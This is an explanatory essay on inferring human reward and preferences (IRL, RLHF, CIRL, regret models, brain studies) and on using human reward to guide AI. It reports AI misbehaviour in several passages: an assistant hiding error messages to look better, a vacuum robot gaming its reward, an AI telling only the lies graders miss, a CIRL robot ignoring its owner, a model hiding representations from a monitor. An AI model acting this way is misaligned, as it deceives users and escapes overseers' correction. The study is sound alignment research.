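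Inferred reward can differ from received reward when an observer assumes the wrong discount factor. Suppose someone is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a treat ten steps away. If their discount factor is 0.9, the treat is worth about 2.9. An observer who assumes 0.8 will estimate it at 9.3, more than three times its actual value.

Habit causes a different kind of error. A woman whose office has moved still drives to the old building on three mornings out of ten because she isn't thinking about where she is going. With σ at 1, the Boltzmann rule implies that the new office is worth only 0.85 more to her than the old one, although going to the old one only makes her late. She turns the car round as soon as she notices, which shows that she went there by mistake.

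An inferred reward can also reflect a person's skill. *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of an expert player who always goes for nearby targets first. IRL would learn from this that nearby targets have a high reward, but the player may just want to hit as many targets as possible and know that this is the quickest way. According to the paper, functions learned from people in this way may not represent reward in the ordinary sense.

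### False beliefs

Someone who thinks a safe short cut is dangerous will avoid it, and an observer who knows it is safe may conclude that the person enjoys the longer walk. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang describe a randomised trial of how such beliefs affect the feedback people give. Their 211 participants, mostly students, helped to plan routes for an elf who had to fetch a cookie without falling into holes. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. Participants never saw the elf walk, so they could not check what they had been told.

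Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge. They then gave feedback by comparing pairs of routes, correcting routes, and placing obstacles to make the elf replan. The researchers scored how closely this feedback matched the best routes for slippery ground. The table gives the effect of the slippery instruction compared with the stable one, in standard deviations.

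| Scenery | Rated risk | Feedback, by way of rated risk | Feedback, by other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1.33 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Ice | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The instruction clearly changed the feedback, though the goal stayed the same, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the three types of feedback. It is less certain how much of the change came from beliefs, because one instruction began "BE CAREFUL!" and the other "Relax", and participants may partly have taken them as hints about which route to choose. The study also did not fit a reward function. But an algorithm given the fact that the ground was stable would need another explanation for the detours, such as a dislike of squares near the edge. Shaheen and colleagues cite earlier work in which ignoring such mistaken beliefs led to inferred preferences opposite to the true ones.

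People also judge things they can't fully see. In an example from Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Deceives You*, an AI assistant tries to install some software and can hide the error messages if it fails. Say that a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and an untouched computer is worth 0. A user who sees no error might think there is a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a failure. The return the user believes in is then

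0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5

When a visible failure gets −5 and a hidden one gets −0.5, an algorithm that treats the user's judgements as accurate will infer that hiding the error is an improvement. Lang and colleagues prove that standard methods recover the return the user believes occurred instead of the true return. An algorithm that is given the user's beliefs can correct for this in some cases, but in others the judgements don't contain enough information.

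The user's received reward would also be misleading here. A blank screen may well bring relief, which is a real signal that the user can learn from, but the user wants a working computer.

### Temptation and delay

A student has ten days to write an essay. The effort has a value of −2 on the day she writes it, and handing it in will later have a value of 5. She halves the value of anything that happens after today. Writing today is therefore worth −2 + 2.5 = 0.5 to her, and writing tomorrow is worth (−2 + 5) / 2 = 1.5, so she puts it off. She keeps doing this until the last day, when she writes the essay because the only alternative is not writing one.

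An observer who assumes that she gives the present and the future equal weight would expect her to start promptly if she cared. The theory that she doesn't care correctly predicts her behavior on nine of the ten days. Counting correct predictions is a poor way to choose between theories of what she wants, because it treats the day that matters most the same as the others.

Temptation can hide preferences completely. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, analyses a dieter who chooses a restaurant while calm at home and orders later, surrounded by pastries. The model comes from the economists Gul and Pesendorfer. Each dish has a commitment utility c, its worth to the dieter without temptation, and a temptation utility t. At the table, the dieter orders the dish with the highest c + t. At home, the dieter ranks menus by

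U(menu) = max(c + t) − max(t)

With some invented numbers, two quite different people order the same meal:

| | Salad: c, t | Cake: c, t | Orders | Value of a menu with salad only | Value of a menu with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant cake-eater | 3, 0 | 1, 4 | Cake | 3 | 1 |
| Happy cake-eater | 1, 2 | 3, 2 | Cake | 1 | 3 |

For both people, c + t is 3 for salad and 5 for cake, so we couldn't tell them apart from their dinner orders, however many we observed. Milli proves that any set of orders that fits one person also fits someone whose commitment preferences are exactly the reverse. We can tell the two apart by their choice of restaurant, and Milli shows how to recover the preferences from comparisons between menus. Ten dishes make 1,023 possible menus, but under this model they fall into at most 55 groups, and the person is indifferent between the menus within each group.

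None of these numbers measures the received reward. Cake may taste wonderful to the reluctant eater, or it may disappoint them every time if they want it more than they like it.

### Ends that bring no signal

A parent who buys life insurance will be dead when it pays out, and so will receive no reward signal from the payment. An observer could reasonably infer from the purchase that the family's financial security has high reward for the parent, and this describes the parent's aim better than a record of reward signals would. For acquired ends like this one, inferred reward can differ from received reward without the observer being mistaken.

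People's goals also change, and behaviour collected over a long time can mix old goals with new ones. If a man went out on 80% of Saturdays before his daughter was born and on 20% afterwards, the pooled figure might be 50%, which suggests that he doesn't mind either way, though he had a clear preference in both periods. Someone who wants to help him then has to decide which preferences count. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests that the original ones seem the better standard if the change comes from giving in to temptation, and the new ones if it comes from changed circumstances such as illness or parenthood. An observer can't tell from behaviour alone which kind of change occurred.

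### Preferences that follow regret

Researchers can show people two short pieces of behaviour and ask which is better, instead of watching what people do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots and robots, infers a reward function from such comparisons. Most versions assume that people prefer the piece with more total reward.

Take two clips of a van that is six squares from its destination and loses 1 point per move. In one clip it drives two squares towards the destination, and in the other two squares away. Both clips contain a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose at random. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have certain outcomes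 and there is no discounting,

regret = V*(start) − (total reward + V*(end))

V* is the value of a position if the van drives perfectly from then on. It is −6 at the start, −4 after the good clip and −8 after the bad clip. The regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0 for the good clip and −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4 for the bad clip. With σ at 1, people should prefer the good clip 98% of the time.

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the score by smaller amounts. They taught people the rules, then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. They kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people who understood the task. The loss in the table is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the choices people made.

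| Model | Loss on preferences not used for fitting |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Total reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicts people's choices better than the total reward model, but neither predicts them well. Regret's loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for total reward and 50% for guessing. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed (correlations of at least 0.3), which is more direct evidence for regret.

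Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if people judge by regret and an algorithm assumes they judge by total reward, the algorithm learns approximately the advantage of each action instead of its reward. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best action. For the van, a move towards the destination then scores 0 and a move away scores −2, although the true reward is −1 for both.

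Treating the advantage as reward often does little harm, since a van that maximises the advantage takes the same route as one that maximises the true reward. In the delivery game, both models led to near-perfect driving when they had plenty of data. But the advantage depends on the map in use when it was learned. If roadworks close the direct road, the true reward is still −1 per move, but the learned scores continue to penalise the first moves of the only detour. Small errors can also do serious harm. If the learned scores around a loop add up to more than zero, a van that treats them as reward can do best by circling for ever.

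Regret has its own weakness, because it assumes that people can recognise good behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe someone who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left side of a grid will reappear on the right, next to some treasure. This person approves of moves to the left, so an algorithm that uses the real map infers a large reward on the left. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by its total reward plus the value the person expects to follow, and estimate the reward and the expectation separately. They simulated two people with the same goal, only one of whom believed in the wrap-around, and recovered the same reward function from both. Reducing the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took roughly 15,000 comparisons, and real people may not fit the model. *SP3O* (2026) proposes another compromise between total reward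 and regret, which assumes only that people understand where the behaviour they are watching tends to lead.

Which model best fits people's preferences also depends on how researchers ask for them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught all participants the same scoring rules, then showed some of them each clip's total reward and others its regret. Each group's preferences moved towards the number it saw, although the researchers didn't tell anyone to use it. Training people to use one of the two measures had a similar effect, and rewording the question sometimes did too. An algorithm with a fixed model of preference could therefore infer different rewards from groups who had learned the same rules.

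In all these experiments, the "true" reward is a points system that the researchers taught the participants. The experiments test whether inference can recover a rule that people are applying, but they provide little evidence about the signals in people's brains.

### Comparing inferred reward with brain activity

Researchers have to look at the brain to find out whether an inferred reward matches a received one. Lee, Oh and Ahn (2024), in *Inverse reinforcement learning captures value representations in the reward circuit*, scanned ten students while they drove on a simulated highway. The students used four buttons to speed up, slow down and steer left or right, and were told to go as fast as possible without crashing. Each drove for four blocks of about nine minutes. An IRL algorithm then trained neural networks on each student's driving to infer a reward for every situation.

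Lee and colleagues averaged these rewards across students for the 12 seconds before and after each overtaking manoeuvre, and compared the resulting curve with average brain activity. In the striatum, the correlation was 0.76 in the dorsal caudate and 0.49 in both the nucleus accumbens and the putamen. The match was weak around crashes.

Ten people are enough to show that the method works in a scanner and that the idea deserves a larger study, but too few to show much more. Lee and colleagues call their study preliminary and planned to recruit up to 50. The scanner took an image every 1.2 seconds, so the 24 seconds contain only about 20 images, and neighbouring ones tend to be similar. Two smooth curves that both rise around overtaking will correlate even if the brain activity reflects excitement or effort rather than reward. Averaging also removes the differences between drivers, which an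 individually fitted reward function should explain. The weak result for crashes is also a concern, since a crash should be the clearest case of a bad outcome.

Other studies test prediction errors rather than reward itself. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) fitted a learning model to people's choices in an investment game, allowing for their attitudes to risk. The model's prediction errors correlated with activity in an area extending into the ventral striatum. This supports the model of learning but doesn't identify the reward function, because prediction errors depend on expectations as well as reward.

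One could try to work back from the error to the reward. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) suggests doing this with signals from the brain's dopamine system, which most comparisons of inferred reward with brain activity have not used. Rearranging the formula for the error gives

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

On the mouse's third piece of cheese, the error was 0.25, the tone's value was 0.75 and nothing followed, so r is correctly recovered as 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. To do the same for a person, we would need to know the values V, and estimating them from choices brings back the problems of inference. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* adds that the error signals vary across the dopamine system, depend on the body's internal state and change over time.

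A more demanding version of the driving study would test whether each driver's brain activity fits their own inferred reward better than it fits another driver's. Even a clear match would not show that the signal is a received reward. To show that, researchers would have to change the signal and see whether the person then learned to drive differently.

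## Human reward as a guide for AI

AI designers could use human reward in two quite different ways. They could build a machine that learns what people value and tries to provide it, or they could give the machine a reward function modelled on human drives. A robot that has learned its owner's values brings the owner a coffee, while a robot with a copy of the owner's drives wants the coffee for itself. (People who favour copying drives have sympathy in mind, not thirst.)

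### A robot that learns from its owner

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worked on the first inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms, argues that AI agents should derive their objectives from learning what individual people value. In Butlin's description of this approach, an AI that served the public might learn what many people value and promote an aggregate of those values.

The alternative is to write the objective down in advance, which is easy to get wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

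Plain inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) doesn't solve the problem either. A robot that inferred a person's reward function and adopted it would want coffee for itself in the mornings, instead of wanting to make it for the person. IRL also assumes that the person acts efficiently, but someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher because they never show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

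Cooperative IRL (CIRL) treats the problem as a game between a human and a robot. The human knows a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants, while the robot knows only how likely each possible θ is. At every step both see the state, both act, and both get the same reward:

r = R(s, a_human, a_robot; θ)

Because the human and the robot share the same reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, and nobody has to program either behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the two can act optimally by considering only the current state and the robot's current beliefs about θ.

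In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. The robot starts with no information about θ and assumes that the human makes whatever is worth most right now.

| Human makes | Reward now | Robot concludes | Robot makes | Total reward |
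|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5, probably well below | 90 staples | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 51.00 |

By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 in reward now but gains about 4 overall. The robot's resulting belief is slightly wrong but more useful. IRL's assumption that people behave efficiently can therefore fail because they are trying to help. In simulations with 500 random reward functions, robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones.

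The simulated humans knew exactly what they wanted and their goals, represented by θ, never changed, whereas real people misjudge their goals and adopt new ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also accept that the best pair of policies requires more coordination than is feasible in practice.

### Which values to learn

CIRL does not specify what θ stands for. Butlin points out that people value things in several ways, and that an AI could learn any of them. For example, a woman might want to read more but spend her evenings on her phone.

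| What the AI learns | What it finds | What it might offer her |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | She picks up the phone | More to scroll through |
| Attitudes, such as desires and beliefs about what is good | She wants to finish a novel | A quiet hour with the novel |
| Values that her brain has learned by RL | The phone has a high stored value | More to scroll through |
| Innate dispositions, including her reward function | Novelty and approval are rewarding | Any source of novelty and approval |

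Butlin tests a target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life good, so Butlin uses widely accepted goods as a rough guide, including pleasure, happiness, friendship, virtue, knowledge and achievement. Butlin is also wary of any target that would give a high score to a life in Nozick's experience machine.

A life high in innate reward would be better than one might expect. If people can get a lot of social reward only from real friendships and family ties, such a life would include plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It might lack knowledge and achievement, but if progress in learning is rewarding, it would include some of these too.

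The supposition about friendship is doubtful, and a lot depends on it. A program that flattered its user all day might supply approval without friendship, much as saccharin tastes sweet without supplying sugar.

Butlin also gives reasons for pessimism about using human reward to guide AI. If Barto is right to put the critic outside the learner, the reward signal is just an input to one part of the mind, and brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life. People seem to learn values through several systems. If these have different reward functions, there is no single human reward function for an AI to learn. If RL is a poor model of human choice, there may be no human reward function at all. The reasons for pessimism seem stronger, because an AI that set out to maximise innate reward would look for the easiest way to trigger it.

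### Values that don't fit on one scale

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to representing anyone's values by a single reward function or utility function. (A utility function gives higher numbers to outcomes that the person prefers.)

A reward function that depends only on the present state can miss the value of keeping a promise. Giving Anna £20 matters more if you promised it to her last week. A designer can add the promise to the state, as with the mouse's hunger, but would have to anticipate everything in the past that might matter. A utility function over whole histories of events avoids this problem, but it is so flexible that it can explain any behaviour, like the reward function under which the lottery player wants to do exactly what he does.

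Neither kind of function can represent values that a person can't compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If neither option seems better, a utility function has to give both the same number. A slightly higher salary abroad would then make moving the better option, but many people would still be undecided. Experiments have also found such gaps in people's preferences.

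Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person first judges the options by separate concepts, such as freedom and security, then weighs these concepts against each other as far as possible, and finally decides, perhaps with some comparisons unresolved. Modelling all three stages would capture why the person preferred something, which should help an AI predict their view of a new option.

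They also address Mindermann and Armstrong's problem of the unknown planner by assuming that people's mistakes come from limited time and mental resources. This assumption rules out the man who wants to be poor but is very bad at achieving it, and it gives more weight to choices that people make after long thought. Behaviour alone can't confirm the assumption, but it is more believable than treating every mistake as random.

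One proposal is to align an AI with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with the sum of everyone's preferences. The people affected would negotiate these standards. A good assistant still has to find out what the person it is helping wants, so the proposal reduces the need to infer values but doesn't remove it.

### From one value to another

People have many more values than their behavior reveals. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. Someone who has never encountered a scorpion has had no chance to demonstrate this value. Yet we can be confident that a stranger such as Emmanuel Macron's cousin shares it, because a scorpion threatens health, which nearly everyone values.

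De Font-Reaulx therefore proposes that an AI should infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person values:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Impact(o, x) is the expected value of x if o happens, minus its expected value if o doesn't happen. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 30% to 10%. The impact is 0.1 × (−10) − 0.3 × (−10) = 2, so being vaccinated is worth 2 to her, though its intrinsic value is 0. If she were already immune, being vaccinated would be worth 0.

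An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm given data on Miriam getting vaccinated might set r(vaccinated) to 2. It would then predict that she would want the vaccine even if she were immune, and this reward would give no basis for predicting that she would avoid a coughing colleague. This criticism applies mainly to simple models. If the model includes the flu and Miriam's beliefs about the vaccine, IRL can assign the reward to staying healthy.

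The proposal also assumes that people's values stay rationally connected. A man who keeps pursuing money after losing interest in everything it buys would mislead an AI that reasoned this way. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only because they think it is harmless.

### Doubts about inferring values

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote *Reward Function Design*, is not convinced that IRL or CIRL would make very powerful AI safe. One of his doubts is that an AI that builds its own model of the world has no label on the part that represents a human, let alone the human's values, which makes it hard to point the AI at the right target. A defender of these methods could reply that language models already have usable concepts of people and their wishes.

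Another doubt about CIRL is whether the robot will keep deferring to its owner. The robot pays attention to its owner because the owner knows θ, so once it is certain that θ is 0.25, it will go on making staples whatever the owner says. This does no harm if the robot is right, but a robot with a faulty model of human behaviour could become certain of the wrong answer. Defenders of CIRL would have to make the robot uncertain about its model as well as about θ.

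Byrnes also questions whether it is progress for an AI to learn what a person wants right now and then want the same thing. This is a fair objection to plain IRL, but a CIRL robot doesn't adopt its owner's wants, and θ can include the owner's hopes for the distant future.

CIRL also partly addresses wireheading, because the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, not a signal the robot could tamper with. But a real robot would have to learn from some signal, so this answer works better in theory than in practice. Byrnes also suspects that the most powerful algorithms won't be compatible with IRL, though nobody can check this yet.

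### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Byrnes expects advanced AI will eventually learn the way he thinks the brain does, by RL combined with a model of the world. Someone will have to write its reward function. He complains that RL textbooks spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He wants a research field devoted to "reward function design".

Most existing reward functions are what Byrnes calls "behaviourist", meaning they depend only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* discusses a proposal of this kind from the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. An AI asked to improve someone's fitness would get a reward based on their heart rate, sleep and step count, and their satisfaction would be used to adjust the formula.

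Byrnes objects to behaviourist rewards because a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a lie earns an AI a reward of 2 and getting caught brings a penalty of 10. If the programmers catch one lie in ten, the average reward for lying is 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the AI learns to lie. If they catch nine in ten, the average is −7, but an AI that can predict which lies they will miss still learns to tell those.

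People sometimes behave well even when nobody could find out. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers to buy his spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens. He wouldn't press it, even though no one would ever know. He thinks people can act this way because human reward responds to thoughts as well as to events.

Byrnes's simplest example is a spider. Innate circuits can detect a spider in view, but not one that has crawled behind the sofa. If the spider were unpleasant only when seen, people could solve the problem by closing their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to predict its own innate reaction and that this prediction can trigger a real negative reward, so merely believing that there is a spider behind the sofa is unpleasant.

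The same mechanism would let people feel for a friend who is far away. *Social drives 1*, also by Byrnes, describes four kinds of social reward:

| | They aren't thinking about me | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: I like them to be happy | Approval: I like them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: I like them to suffer | Provocation: I like to pick a fight |

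Imagined approval can also feel rewarding. Someone who puts on the kind of jeans their friends like may feel a little pride just from picturing their friends' reaction. Byrnes guesses that some people imagine approval like this 10,000 times a day.

Byrnes hopes to find the principle behind these drives. Copying them wholesale would copy their faults. Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, which gives people a reason to help, but also to look away or decide that the sufferer is an enemy. It can also motivate someone to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval usually stops people from doing this. An AI with plenty of sympathy and no interest in approval might put everyone in an experience machine.

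### Support from neuroscience

Adam Marblestone similarly argues in the magazine Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules, but have hardly explored which signals should train the network. He adopts Byrnes's division of the brain into a "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex and striatum, and a "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem is mostly innate and provides the rewards.

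This division makes it puzzling that Marblestone would feel ashamed of a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires, since evolution can't have built in a circuit for "scientist whose work I admire". Byrnes proposes that the brain contains "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn which thoughts predict each innate reaction. For instance, babies laugh when something seems slightly dangerous but they are basically safe, as in tickling. A Thought Assessor could learn to predict laughter from more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, such as a joke.

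The evidence for different parts of the theory varies a lot.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Innate circuits drive some social behaviour | Hypothalamic circuits for loneliness and mating in mice | Supported in mice |
| The brain can compute rewards by internal comparison | Songbird dopamine neurons respond to how well a note matches a remembered song | Supported in birds |
| The brain has many different training signals | Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron | Suggestive |
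| Evolution put much of its detailed design into the steering subsystem | These regions and the midbrain have a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types | Suggestive |
| Thought Assessors connect learned concepts to innate reactions | Indirect | Hypothesis |
| A single circuit produces both compassion and spite | Nobody has identified its neurons | Hypothesis |

Byrnes describes the proposed compassion circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which he subtitles "a sketch". When a person thinks of someone else, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily sensations. It can then treat any feeling that arises as the other person's.

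Testing this in humans will be hard. The hypothalamus is too small to see easily on ordinary brain scans, according to an interview from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London. Marblestone expects that testing Thought Assessors properly would require very large brain-mapping projects. His essay adds little independent support for the idea, because he takes it from Byrnes.

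### Values from culture and experience

Beren Millidge, who helped develop the model with separate values for food and water, thinks innate drives explain much less. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), he argues that human values are mainly concepts people absorb from language and culture. Once people have food and shelter, innate rewards become too sparse to guide most decisions, so people rely on their culture's ideas of what they should do. The brain learns these concepts by prediction, much as a language model does, and then attaches reward to them. Reward can also spread by association, so someone who often hears a policy they like mentioned alongside another may come to favour both.

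Millidge calls the account highly speculative. If it is right, an AI could learn human values from text without having human drives, some of which he would prefer to leave out. The AI would still need training to act on those values, and protection against anyone who exploited errors in them. Millidge considers learning the concepts the easiest part.

Byrnes replies that people absorb culture, especially from those they admire, because innate drives make them want to. He adds that people who are warm and well fed still care about status. Millidge accepts that status is innately rewarding, but notes that each culture has its own ways to earn it. So their disagreement about humans is mostly one of degree. The difference matters more for AI, because a language model absorbs culture whether or not it has any drive to.

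Shard theory, by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, emphasises individual experience. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. In Turner's example, a good pizza strengthened the thoughts that led to it. A friend's smiles can similarly build up a lasting influence in favour of friendship.

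Two people with the same innate reward function could therefore develop different values. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* compares reward to a chisel that shapes the agent's thinking. On this view, an AI with a copy of the human reward function would also need something like a human childhood to develop human values.

Byrnes agrees that people learn their desires, but thinks the brain soon unlearns any that stop predicting reward. The experiment in which rats gradually stopped working for a cue without food supports his view. The faster people unlearn such desires, the more their values depend on the reward function and the less on their history.

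Upbringing could also explain why people follow norms. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes the theory that people inherit specialised mechanisms for norms and proposes a cultural explanation. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* takes roughly a middle position, in which approval and disapproval pass norms on by acting as reward and punishment. People would then need to find approval rewarding, but wouldn't need innate knowledge of the norms.

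Institutions also shape human behavior. Parents, colleagues and courts correct people throughout their lives, and most people depend too much on others to ignore these corrections. An AI that had human drives but didn't need anyone's help might behave considerably worse than a human.

### Models that learn from text first

Current language models learn from vast amounts of human text before they receive any reward, which makes it much easier for them to learn what people value. For example, they can learn from text that scorpions are dangerous without seeing anyone get stung. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) found that a language model's internal representations already contained information about human wellbeing, without special training. Judgements based on these representations were about as accurate as those of BERT-large, an older model that scored 74.6% after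 training on a dataset of ethical judgements.

This result supports Millidge's prediction that text alone can produce concepts of human values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think language models may learn roughly what words like "helpful" mean. But a model can represent wellbeing accurately without acting to promote it.

CIRL describes chatbots only loosely. As in CIRL, users can explain what they want and the chatbot can ask, but RLHF typically trains the chatbot to score highly on one inferred reward function instead of leaving it uncertain about what its user wants. The objection to putting all values on one scale therefore applies to RLHF. Anthropic's use of a written constitution, which another model interprets to produce a reward, is closer to the idea of standards for a role, though the reward is still a number.

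Byrnes's argument is weaker for these models, whose good behaviour he attributes mainly to imitation of human text. Marblestone likewise accepts that Byrnes's theory would contribute little to AI safety if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence. But Byrnes expects RL to make up a growing share of training, which would worsen the problem of penalising only what the grader catches. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 followed its grader more closely as RL continued, which gives this worry some support.

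Some human rewards respond to thoughts, and developers could try to imitate these by basing a model's reward partly on what its internal activity represents. A penalty for representing a lie might make the model more honest, but it might also teach it to represent lies in a form that the developers can't detect, much as people who find it unpleasant to see suffering can learn to look away.
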